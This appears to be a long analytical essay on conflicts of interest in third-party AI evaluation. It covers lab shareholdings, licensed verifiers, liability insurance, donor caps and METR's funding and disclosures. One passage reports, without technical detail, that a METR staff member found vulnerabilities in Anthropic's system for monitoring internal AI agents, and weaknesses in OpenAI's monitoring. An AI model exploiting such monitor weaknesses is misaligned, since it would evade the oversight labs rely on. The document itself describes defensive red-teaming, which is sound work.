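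Anthropic's stake in Goodfire is probably too small to matter much. If the funding round bought a fifth of Goodfire, Anthropic got 0.4 percent of the company, before later rounds diluted it. According to Mowshowitz, The Information has reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. At that price, 0.4 percent would be worth about $20 million, a small sum for a lab that expects to spend $1 billion on evaluation.

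A lab that owned a larger stake in an evaluator, say a third, might press it to be harsh about competitors, or might learn their secrets from it. But the lab would also profit when the evaluator won more work, so it might instead prefer that the evaluator keep competitors happy.

OpenAI's reported interest in buying Goodfire is more troubling than Anthropic's shares. Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable on its own, which reflects well on its motives. But an offer of that size is far larger than any assessment fee, and investors who hope for another have a reason to want good relations with OpenAI. A ban on payments that depend on findings would not prevent this, because a lab can offer to buy an evaluator without mentioning its findings.

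Existing rules deal with these links only partly. Anthropic's principle that an evaluator should not own shares in the lab it evaluates does not cover a lab that owns shares in the evaluator. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter bars evaluators that labs own or govern, but a lab with a stake below 1 percent does not own or control the evaluator in the ordinary sense. A better rule would require evaluators to disclose any stake a lab holds in them, however small, and forbid merger talks during an assessment and for a year or two afterwards.

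### The White House accord

The labs made these arrangements under a promise to the American government. In September 2026 they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which, according to Anthropic, companies pledged to partner with "independent external auditors or evaluators". The labs aim to hire them by the end of the year.

Each lab has so far chosen its own evaluators. Anthropic is working with METR, Accenture and SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and is in early discussions with others, including the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI says its four agreements fulfil its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz finds that plausible but points out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised more when he pledged employee-like access on 12 September. Transluce says its access is not comparable to that.

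A deadline of a few months probably favours evaluators that a lab already knows, or a large firm that can supply staff at once. It leaves little time to set up a pooled fund with a board that nobody distrusts. Temporary arrangements could then become the norm. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) warns that evaluation on the companies' terms could reinforce a narrow purpose that suits developers, and notes that such evaluation now relies on the goodwill of a few developers.

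Some states now legally require audits instead of relying on goodwill, but the lab still hires the auditor. Illinois's SB 315, as quoted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), requires large developers to "annually retain a third party" for an independent audit. This arrangement resembles Gujarat's original rule for factories, which led to many false audit reports. The Illinois audit checks whether a company complies with the law's requirements, which leaves much to the auditor's judgement.

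### Licensed private verifiers

Other proposals would have the state license the evaluators. A government would set safety outcomes, and private bodies called independent verification organisations (IVOs) would compete to certify that developers meet them. Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar, developed the idea under the name "regulatory markets". She wrote an early version in 2019 with Jack Clark, who was then at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, has argued for a similar system, comparing it to the supervision of banks. The nonprofit Fathom turned Ball's version into model legislation.

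Supporters of private verifiers argue that legislators and officials understand the most advanced models less well than the labs do, and that fixed rules would soon be out of date. They say private verifiers could pay for scarce experts and change their methods as models change, and that competition would reward those with better or cheaper tests. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, which the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) republished, describes the resulting bills.

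| Measure | Status in late 2026 | Who approves the verifiers | Why a developer would use one |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (federal) | Introduced in the House in July | A federal licence | The largest developers would have to |
| SB 813 (California) | Failed this session | The state attorney general | A shield from lawsuits over harm |
| Connecticut's pilot | Became law in spring | The consumer protection department, up to five | Help in court, short of a full shield |

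In all three, the developer would typically select and pay its verifier. The model is therefore a form of client-pays with a licence added, and the essay's main objection is that verifiers would have a financial incentive to be lenient. An early text of SB 813 told the attorney general to write rules on conflicts of interest, including reports on a verifier's donors and directors. Such rules can reveal who funds and directs a verifier, but they don't remove its incentive to please the developer to win its next contract.

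Supporters can reply that a verifier would also fear losing its licence, and this would help somewhat. In the earlier example of a $1.9 million contract, an evaluator needed $7.6 million of other income for honesty to be the more profitable choice. If being caught also meant losing the licence, and with it the contract, the evaluator would need $5.7 million, assuming that a lab never dismisses an evaluator for a lenient report. Adding back-checks on a quarter of reports would reduce this to about $0.8 million, compared with $2.7 million for back-checks without a licence. A licence is therefore most useful when somebody repeats enough of the work to catch a lenient verifier.

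The state also has to be willing to revoke licences. Connecticut would have at most five verifiers, and perhaps only one or two would understand a particular danger, so officials might hesitate to remove a bad one. Federal overseers could notice problems sooner if verifiers reported to them, as the FRONTIER Act would require. But the overseers would need enough technical staff to recognise a weak audit, and the case for private verifiers is based on the assumption that governments lack such staff.

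Competition among verifiers could make matters worse where a certificate brings legal protection. A lab that mainly wants protection from lawsuits, rather than to learn about its own models, needs only a certificate that a court will accept, so it may choose the verifier that asks for the fewest changes over the best tester. Issuers had the same choice among credit rating agencies, and S&P's ratings rose after it began to charge them.

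This flaw is fairly easy to repair. A legislature could keep licensed private verifiers paid by the labs, but have a public agency assign them at a fixed fee. Gujarat's regulator eventually did roughly this, and evidence from laboratory experiments suggests that taking away the choice of verifier matters more than changing the source of the money. Competition would be weaker, since verifiers would no longer win customers by having better tests. The agency could offset some of this by giving more work to verifiers whose results hold up in back-checks.

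### Compulsory insurance

AI Frontiers prefers requiring developers to buy liability insurance. The insurer would pay when a model caused harm for which the developer was legally responsible, so its own money would be at stake when it judged the risk. It could hire an evaluator before setting the price, and the developer would pay for the evaluation indirectly through the premium.

Suppose a policy covers up to $1 billion, and the true chance of a full claim is 2 percent a year. An insurer that believes a lenient report and puts the chance at 1 percent will charge $10 million a year too little. If it overestimates the risk, it will lose the customer to another insurer. Unlike a lab or a worried philanthropist, the insurer loses money from errors in either direction, so it has a reason to want an accurate report.

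Insurers have sometimes improved safety by inspecting what they insure. In the nineteenth century, American companies that insured steam boilers employed engineers to inspect them, because each explosion cost the insurer money. Explosions were common enough that insurers could learn which boilers were safe and which precautions worked. AI disasters might be so rare that insurers would collect premiums for decades before discovering that they had charged too little.

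The rarity of claims also brings back the problem of labs shopping for opinions. If three insurers honestly disagree about a lab's risk, the lab will tend to buy from the one that underestimates it most. That insurer would soon learn to raise its price if claims were frequent, but without claims it would look like the best-run insurer in the market.

Another difficulty is that an insurer cares only about losses up to its policy limit. Suppose a safeguard would lower the chance of a $100 billion disaster by a tenth of a percentage point. The safeguard would be worth $100 million to the public but only $1 million to an insurer whose policy stops at $1 billion, so the insurer would not insist on it if it cost $20 million. This gap is probably largest for the dangers that AI evaluators worry about most.

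Nuclear power offers a partial answer. American reactor owners must buy private insurance, now $500 million per site, and beyond that they share the cost of an accident up to about $16 billion, so each has a reason to care how safely the others run their plants. But the law caps the owners' liability at that level, and the federal regulator still keeps its own inspectors at the plants. Insurance for AI would probably also have to work alongside public inspection.

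Insurers may not want to cover AI. In late 2025 several American insurers, including W. R. Berkley, asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from some of their policies. If a law required labs to carry insurance that nobody would sell, it could shut the labs down or push the state into providing the insurance and setting its price. Insurance would also not cover some harms, because no court would hold the developer liable for them or because nobody could trace them to one model.

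An insurer's evaluator also reports to the insurer, not the public, and the insurer has little reason to publish the findings and may treat them as a commercial secret. Customers would see the premium at most. A legislature that chose insurance would therefore need to require publication. It could combine the two models by letting the insurer choose from the licensed verifiers, so that the state checked their competence and the lab no longer chose its evaluator.

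### Limits on income, jobs and other services

Until such laws exist, it will remain common for labs to pay their own auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose safeguards for this arrangement, drawn largely from financial auditing. These would limit how much of an auditor's income may come from one client, require cooling-off periods when people move between labs and auditors, and bar auditors from selling certain other services to the labs they audit.

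An income limit is much harder for small evaluators to meet than for large ones. If no lab could provide more than 20 percent of an evaluator's income, a specialist that worked for three labs would have to earn at least 40 percent elsewhere, perhaps from governments or insurers, and many specialists couldn't. Accenture would easily meet the limit, because even $200 million a year is about 0.3 percent of its revenue. The limit would constrain large firms more if it applied to the unit that does the work, which in Accenture's case is Faculty.

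A ban on other services would deal with Accenture more directly. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act stopped American auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, after Enron had shown how much such work could be worth. An equivalent rule would make Accenture choose between evaluating Anthropic's models and helping Anthropic's customers install them. It might well choose the installation work, and Anthropic would lose an evaluator with a lot of staff and money. That loss seems acceptable, since the same staff could evaluate a lab with which Accenture does no other business.

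OpenAI's programme already has rules on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A three-month cooling-off period would hardly be an obstacle for an evaluator who hoped to join the lab, but a two-year one might discourage good people from becoming evaluators. Evaluation organisations could reduce this problem by paying departing staff for part of the wait, though small nonprofits would need extra money from their funders to do so.

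Stan reports that in the labs' negotiations, the parties discussed banning evaluators from working inside two labs at once, to stop secrets from travelling between them. Such a ban would work against these remedies, because an evaluator would depend on one lab for all its embedded work and would have no other embedded client to lose if it were caught being lenient. An evaluator could protect most of the same secrets without depending on a single lab by keeping separate teams that share no files and requiring a waiting period before anyone changes teams.

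## AI evaluators paid by donors: caps, exclusions and disputes over independence

Some evaluators refuse fees from AI labs and rely on donations. METR is the best known, and its donors have funded several reports that found fault with labs. But donors can withhold future funding just as labs can, and several of the largest donors to AI safety have also invested in Anthropic.

### METR's donors

METR got its first large grant in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. The project backed METR jointly with the research institute RAND, and METR's share was about $17 million. METR's other supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, individuals at the trading firm Jane Street, and Britain's AI Security Institute. Some of its money comes from pooled funds such as Longview Philanthropy's, and some comes from grants recommended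 by the Survival and Flourishing Fund. A contract with the European AI Office provides a small part of its income.

METR publishes this list without amounts, so readers can't tell whether the twenty donors gave similar sums or one gave far more than the rest.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given METR access to models and free tokens. METR calls the free tokens "significant" and uses them for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. A lab that withdrew them would therefore disrupt work unrelated to testing its models.

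METR used to accept some gifts from lab employees, and in 2025 it was still open to them if the donor was not a senior decision-maker and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. It now refuses all donations made "by or at the direction of" employees of the leading labs. The words "at the direction of" matter because many wealthy Americans give through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity that legally owns the money but nearly always follows the donor's wishes. The ban doesn't mention former employees or investors, who may own as many shares as current employees do.

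METR also has a conflict-of-interest policy for its staff, and Bak-Coleman quotes its central test. METR lists every potential conflict of the people working on an assessment, along with what each of them contributed, and asks whether a reasonable outsider who read the list would have "materially less trust" in the result. It tries to remove such conflicts and discloses those it can't. The test is sensible, but METR applies it to itself, and people tend to think that outsiders would trust them. An outside panel could apply the test more convincingly.

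### Gifts from lab employees

Other organisations have set different rules on whose money they accept. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), led by the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage, accepts gifts from lab employees who are not executives. Brundage defends this by saying that people inside the labs know where the problems are and want more accountability. AVERI had raised $7.5 million by its launch in January 2026, from donors that included Coefficient Giving and a company that insures AI products.

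*Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* explains that AVERI helps set standards for audits and doesn't perform them. AVERI therefore needs a strict rule less than METR does, because it has no verdict on a particular lab to soften. Still, a lax standard would save every lab money, which could benefit lab employees who own shares.

Excluding only executives as donors protects an evaluator from donors who could cancel its access. Ordinary engineers can't do that, but their shares also lose value after a damaging report.

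Transluce, which tests models and investigates incidents, also takes donations from lab employees. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that 32 percent of its 2025 revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6 percent from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. People may not evaluate a lab's systems if they work for the lab, or if they, their spouses or their dependants have a significant financial interest in it. Transluce holds no shares in AI developers.

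Few evaluators publish figures as awkward as these, but they don't show whether the 32 percent came from one person or fifty. Transluce also counts only people who worked for a lab when they gave, so the figure would exclude a donation from an engineer who left Anthropic last year with $50 million in shares.

### Counting donors

Donors' shares of an evaluator's income are a better measure of its dependence than a list of their names. Dividing 1 by the sum of the squared shares gives the number of equal donors that would produce the same concentration. Economists call that sum the Herfindahl index and use it to measure market concentration. The sum is also the chance that two dollars picked at random from the income came from the same donor.

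Suppose one donor provides 60 percent of an evaluator's income and four others provide 10 percent each. The squares of these shares add up to 0.36 + 4 × 0.01 = 0.40, and 1 ÷ 0.40 is 2.5, so the evaluator is as dependent on its donors as if it had two and a half equal ones.

| Sources of income | Sum of squared shares | Equivalent number of equal donors |
|---|---|---|
| One donor at 60%, four at 10% | 0.40 | 2.5 |
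| Five donors at 20% | 0.20 | 5 |
| Ten unrelated donors at 10% | 0.10 | 10 |
| Ten donors at 10%, six of them drawing on one fortune | 0.40 | 2.5 |
| Ten gifts of $1 million, plus $5 million of free computing from one lab | 0.16 | 6.4 |

The evaluator in the fourth row appears to have ten donors but is no better off than the one in the first row, because it would lose 60 percent of its income if the person behind the six gifts lost interest.

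The same calculation gives a rough idea of how concentrated Transluce's funding is. If Anthropic's employees count as one donor and OpenAI's as another, their squared shares add up to 0.106. Even if the rest of the money came from thousands of small donors, Transluce would have the equivalent of at most 9.4 equal donors. If the rest came from a single foundation, the figure would be 2.0. Counting a company's employees as one donor is harsh, since they don't act together, but a fall in the company's share price would affect all their gifts at once.

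The measure has a serious limitation, because it is based on money and does not account for donors' opinions. Ten unrelated donors still count as ten separate donors even if they all think that rogue AI is the only danger worth studying.

### What a cap costs

*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, an essay on how to organise the testing of AI models, argues that "no one funder should be the linchpin" of any evaluator. A donor cap applies this principle by limiting the share of an evaluator's funding that can come from one donor. How much money the evaluator gives up under a cap depends on how much its other donors give.

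Under a 20 percent cap, the evaluator in the first row of the table would lose half its $10 million budget unless other donors gave more. Its largest donor gave $6 million and the others gave $4 million in total. With the cap, the largest donor could give only $1 million, which is 20 percent of the new $5 million budget. The evaluator would then have the equivalent of five equal donors. To keep the whole $6 million, it would need a total of $24 million from other donors, because each extra dollar from them lets it accept only another 25 cents from the largest donor.

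An evaluator could reduce the effect of a cap on its budget by accepting the excess as an endowment. If the donor gave the other $5 million this way, a 4 percent payout would add $200,000 a year that nobody could withdraw. A founder might also phase the cap in over several years, since almost every new organisation starts with one or two donors.

American tax law already contains something like a donor cap, and its history of exceptions is instructive. Many charities keep their status as public charities by showing that at least a third of their support over five years comes from the public. One donor's gifts count as public support only up to 2 percent of the total. The evaluator in the example would count $200,000 from each of its five donors, or 10 percent of its income, and fail the one-third test. (A more flexible test might still save it.)

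The law counts a donor, their close relatives and any companies they largely control as one donor. But money from another public charity generally counts in full, unless the original donor earmarked it. If the $6 million passed through such a charity first, the evaluator's public support would rise from 10 to 68 percent, although the money came from the same person. Donors could avoid any cap that considers only the immediate source of the money in the same way.

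A stricter cap could count all gifts from the same fortune as coming from one donor, including gifts made through a fund that gets most of its money from that fortune. Donors who share an employer, an adviser or a philosophy may also act alike, but grouping them is harder. Many evaluators would find it impossible to meet a cap that treated all effective altruists as one donor, and somebody would have to decide who is an effective altruist.

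### One fortune behind much of the field

The largest fortune funding AI safety belongs to Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, recommends how to spend it, and much of the money passes through the couple's foundation, Good Ventures. Gyges calls Coefficient the main source of money for nonprofit work on AI. It provides more than half of philanthropic spending on AI safety, by rough estimates, though the share depends on what counts as AI safety and which donors publish their grants.

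A funder of that size influences what evaluators study, even without speaking to any of them. In one call for proposals, Open Philanthropy argued that tests of AI capabilities were not on track for the role people expected them to play, and that tighter security would make it harder for outsiders to get access to models. Many researchers would agree, but a group that had planned to study something else would have seen that funding was available for work on these problems.

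Moskovitz also took part in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. The couple have since moved their stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, into a nonprofit vehicle, so they should not profit personally from Anthropic's success. Bak-Coleman expected defenders of the evaluators to cite such transfers and thought this defense missed the point. The transfer removes the most obvious motive but leaves a weaker one, because a charity that owns Anthropic shares has more to give away when they rise. The $500 million stake was only 2.5 percent of a fortune of about $20 billion. If the stake has since grown fivefold and the rest of the fortune has not changed, it is now about 11 percent.

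Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. In 2017, Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Daniela Amodei's brother Dario, now Anthropic's chief executive, was a researcher at OpenAI at the time. Open Philanthropy disclosed Karnofsky's engagement to Daniela Amodei when it announced the grant.

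METR's connection to this money is indirect. It began as a team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Open Philanthropy had funded. Gyges thinks METR has mostly cut the tie, but points out that its recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient funded. Gyges suspects that everyone understood where the money would end up, but admits having no proof. A cap that follows money to its source would count the $10 million as Coefficient's if Coefficient supplied most of the programme's money, whether or not there was such an understanding.

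Other donors besides Coefficient also have a stake. Jaan Tallinn, who has provided most of the money for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led Anthropic's 2021 funding round, and Eric Schmidt, who funds Schmidt Sciences, took part in it. Jane Street has also invested in Anthropic. Under its rule, METR therefore turns down $100 from a junior engineer at Anthropic but can accept far larger gifts from people who may own far more of the company. METR could fix this by asking large donors to declare their holdings in labs and publishing the answers.

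Nobody has shown that any of these donors asked METR to spare Anthropic. A more plausible worry, as with foundations and newsrooms, is that donors influence the work by choosing what to fund. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* warns of both "ideological capture" and capture by industry. It recommends that lawmakers, rather than evaluators, set the criteria for which AI systems need outside verification. That would limit donors' influence over legally required evaluations, but donors would still decide which voluntary ones take place.

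### When FTX's money disappeared

A donor can also lose the money. Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched the FTX Future Fund in February 2022 with plans to give away at least $100 million that year, much of it for work on AI and other threats to humanity's future. FTX went bankrupt in November. The fund's staff resigned that week and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised.

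METR's parent, ARC, had accepted $1.25 million from FTX's foundation and said it would return the money because it thought the money morally belonged to FTX's customers and creditors. Effective Ventures, a group of charities, later agreed to return about $27 million, everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

Losing a donor to fraud is worse than an ordinary donor's departure when past gifts must be repaid. Suppose an evaluator with a $10 million budget caps each donor at 20 percent, and a donor giving the maximum is exposed as a fraud. The evaluator loses $2 million of next year's income. If creditors also reclaim the last two years' gifts, it must find another $4 million, most of which it has already spent on salaries. An endowment from the same donor would be no safer, because creditors could pursue the capital, so only a reserve funded by someone else would protect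 the evaluator.

FTX had also put $500 million into Anthropic in 2022, so for a few months money from the same fortune was invested in a leading lab and promised as grants to people who studied the dangers of labs. FTX's collapse left AI safety more dependent on the Tuna and Moskovitz fortune.

### The AEF-1 standard

Evaluators have tried to settle what independence requires by writing a standard, AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum published in December 2025. It sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum (Transluce, *Governance*), and METR staff contributed to the standard (METR, *November 2025 progress report*, 2025). The Forum says METR, Transluce and SecureBio were among the first to adopt it.

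AEF-1 covers independence, access and transparency. The lab under evaluation may not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator must publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy, and disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation. A checklist turns these conditions into questions, so readers can compare the answers across reports.

Evaluators wrote AEF-1's rules and fill in its checklist themselves. Until 2002, American accountants similarly set their own auditing standards and reviewed one another's work. After the Enron scandal, Congress gave both jobs to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board for audits of public companies. AEF-1 is still much better than nothing, because it gives critics specific rules to criticize.

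*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) goes through the clauses of AEF-1, which people involved in the Forum had pointed to in response to the first post. The table shows four of the gaps in AEF-1, with possible fixes.

| What AEF-1 covers | What it misses | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who work for the lab or a direct competitor during the evaluation | Recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers | Ask about the last four years and any talks about future work |
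| Control of the evaluator by the lab under evaluation | Control by a competing lab, which it only partly addresses through disclosure | Bar control by any lab |
| Shares held by a spouse or dependant | Ties to other relatives, friends and colleagues | Disclose any close relationship with the lab's staff |
| Potential conflicts of the evaluator | Donors' shares in AI companies | Publish large donors' holdings |

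Most of these fixes would be easy to make. The four-year period comes from the scientific journal *PNAS*, which asks researchers to declare competing interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman also complains that AEF-1 is 19 pages long and that about a third of its 39 references are to work by the Forum's own circle. That is a fair criticism of its scholarship, but it doesn't reveal another loophole.

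Bak-Coleman's example of the second gap is Anthropic's small stake in Goodfire, though the public announcements don't say whether it brings any control.

### Ties and findings

In the most serious case in Bak-Coleman's second post, one of the evaluators on METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job. METR could still answer "No" to the checklist's question about simultaneous employment, because job talks don't count as employment.

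METR had disclosed the talks in the same report, which is how Bak-Coleman knew about them. The case therefore shows a gap in the checklist and a tie that many readers would dislike, but it doesn't show concealment or a biased finding. It isn't clear which finding would have pleased Anthropic, since METR's estimate that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed might impress investors and alarm regulators. The simplest remedy would have been to take that person off the project once the talks began. METR is small and might have struggled to find a replacement, but that would be a reason to delay the report rather than accept the conflict.

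In two other cases, contributors to a report had previously worked for OpenAI. A former employee contributed to a METR report on risks at OpenAI and other labs, and a former consultant helped write a Transluce report evaluating GPT-4o, a model the consultant had worked on. People who leave a company may still own shares in it or have friends there, or they may resent it. AEF-1 ought to ask about such jobs, but readers can't tell from them which way to adjust the results.

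Gyges applies the rules for financial auditors to METR. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside, and Gyges thinks METR would fail such a test at Anthropic. That may well be true, but METR discloses "strong social ties" between some of its staff and employees of AI companies in general, which doesn't show who would have to step aside from which assessment. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to publicly review its conflicts of interest. That would be cheap and would settle much of the argument, provided the firm had no business with the labs.

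Gyges also objects that METR, with about 35 people, is too small to keep watch on a company with thousands of employees. This is a good reason to doubt how much METR can see, but not to doubt its honesty. The objection to free tokens is more relevant to independence, because METR would have to raise a lot more in donations to buy them.

METR had already answered part of this criticism in an older statement, quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*. It said that it had not audited GPT-4 or Claude and did not claim to provide "meaningful oversight or accountability", and that its priority was to develop methods others could use. Much of Gyges's anger is directed at Dario Amodei, who compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors that governments place in banks, and METR can't be blamed for that comparison. But METR's answer is less persuasive now that its staff work inside Anthropic and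 Amodei has presented such access as a way to verify that labs keep their safety commitments.

Bak-Coleman's first post maps the ties between labs, donors and the Forum's twelve members to make a different argument, about trust. One METR board member, for example, used to be METR's chief operating officer, helped advise Transluce at its founding, and co-founded the insurer that gave money to AVERI. Bak-Coleman asks how readers would feel if the AI companies were BP and Shell.

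Many people would be suspicious of evaluators paid by donors, and accurate reports alone wouldn't change that. The World Health Organization refused to work with a foundation because its money came from Philip Morris. If the public comes to see AI evaluators the same way, their findings will carry little weight even when they are right. But readers can learn little about whether a particular report is true from the evaluator's funding ties.

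### Unwelcome reports

The best evidence of METR's independence is its criticism of labs, since an evaluator they controlled could have found fewer problems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* reports that in March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. METR later found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring too.

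In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR criticised the lab's survey and said the lab had failed to consider that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it. METR published two versions of the review, the original and one that took account of changes Anthropic was expected to make. Readers could therefore see the criticism as METR first wrote it, which they can't do when an evaluator and a lab agree on a text in private.

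METR's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026) is a less reassuring case. METR assessed the model before its release under an unpaid agreement, and Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary for the model's system card, though METR approved the final text. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview, and ran a few tests of its own over ten business days. It disclosed all of this. Nothing suggests that Anthropic softened the text, but Anthropic could edit it without paying METR, so a cap on donations would not have removed that power.

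*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) argues that independence depends on the whole arrangement, not the evaluator alone. This includes who controls the computing, data, funding and access to models, and whether an evaluator can publish, replicate and continue its work. The paper recommends written access terms that last several years. Donations help with the funding and perhaps the computing, if there are enough of them.

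METR's critics and defenders could test for bias directly by having two evaluators with different donors judge the same evidence from a lab without seeing each other's conclusions. The AI Evaluator Forum has already asked labs to embed several organisations and let them report where they disagree. If METR and an evaluator with no ties to Anthropic disagreed on ten questions about the company, and neither was generally more lenient, METR would be the more lenient one on eight or more of them only about one time in 18. Such a result would be much stronger evidence of bias than any account of who funds METR, although a difference in expertise could also explain it. Comparing the two evaluators' judgments of other labs would help separate these explanations.

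### The price of refusing money

Strict funding rules reduce an evaluator's revenue. If Transluce had applied METR's ban in 2025, it would have lost 38 percent of its revenue, and its other funders would have had to give 61 percent more to make up the difference.

Evaluators that refuse donations from AI company staff are likely to have to turn down more money in the future. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, and its employees have pledged shares worth billions of dollars. Once Anthropic is listed on the stock market, its staff will be able to sell shares easily, and they could become some of the largest donors to AI safety. An evaluator that refuses their gifts may end up relying on Coefficient Giving, whose money it might also have wanted to limit. If it accepts the gifts, its budget will rise and fall with the value of a company it evaluates.

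Less money means fewer staff or lower pay. METR competes with the labs for researchers, and its fundraising has limited how many it can hire. Suppose an evaluator has $7 million a year for staff. It can employ 28 people at $250,000 each, or ten at the $700,000 that a lab might offer. If it gives up 38 percent of that money, it can employ 17 at the lower salary or six at the higher. People who accept the lower salary may be unusually committed, which is good for honesty but may make the staff more alike in their beliefs.

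Some evaluators would rather charge fees. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be fairly compensated, as they are in larger and older industries. Fees would provide income that doesn't come from philanthropists, but they would again let labs choose and dismiss their evaluators, unless someone else assigned the work.

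A fund with outside managers could make lab employees' gifts safer. It would sell donated stock at once, pool the proceeds with other money, and choose the recipients without consulting the donors. An employee who disliked a report could stop giving to the fund but couldn't single out the evaluator that wrote it. To keep its grants steady, the fund could spend each year's gifts over the following three or four years. It would still need to cap the share of its money that comes from any one lab's employees, because a large enough group could put pressure on the managers.

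Rules for people with conflicts of interest can also have fewer drawbacks than a complete ban. Bak-Coleman cites the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology, whose panels let an expert with a conflict join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations the conflict affects. Similarly, an evaluator could let a former lab employee explain how the lab's systems work but leave the conclusions to colleagues who have never worked there.
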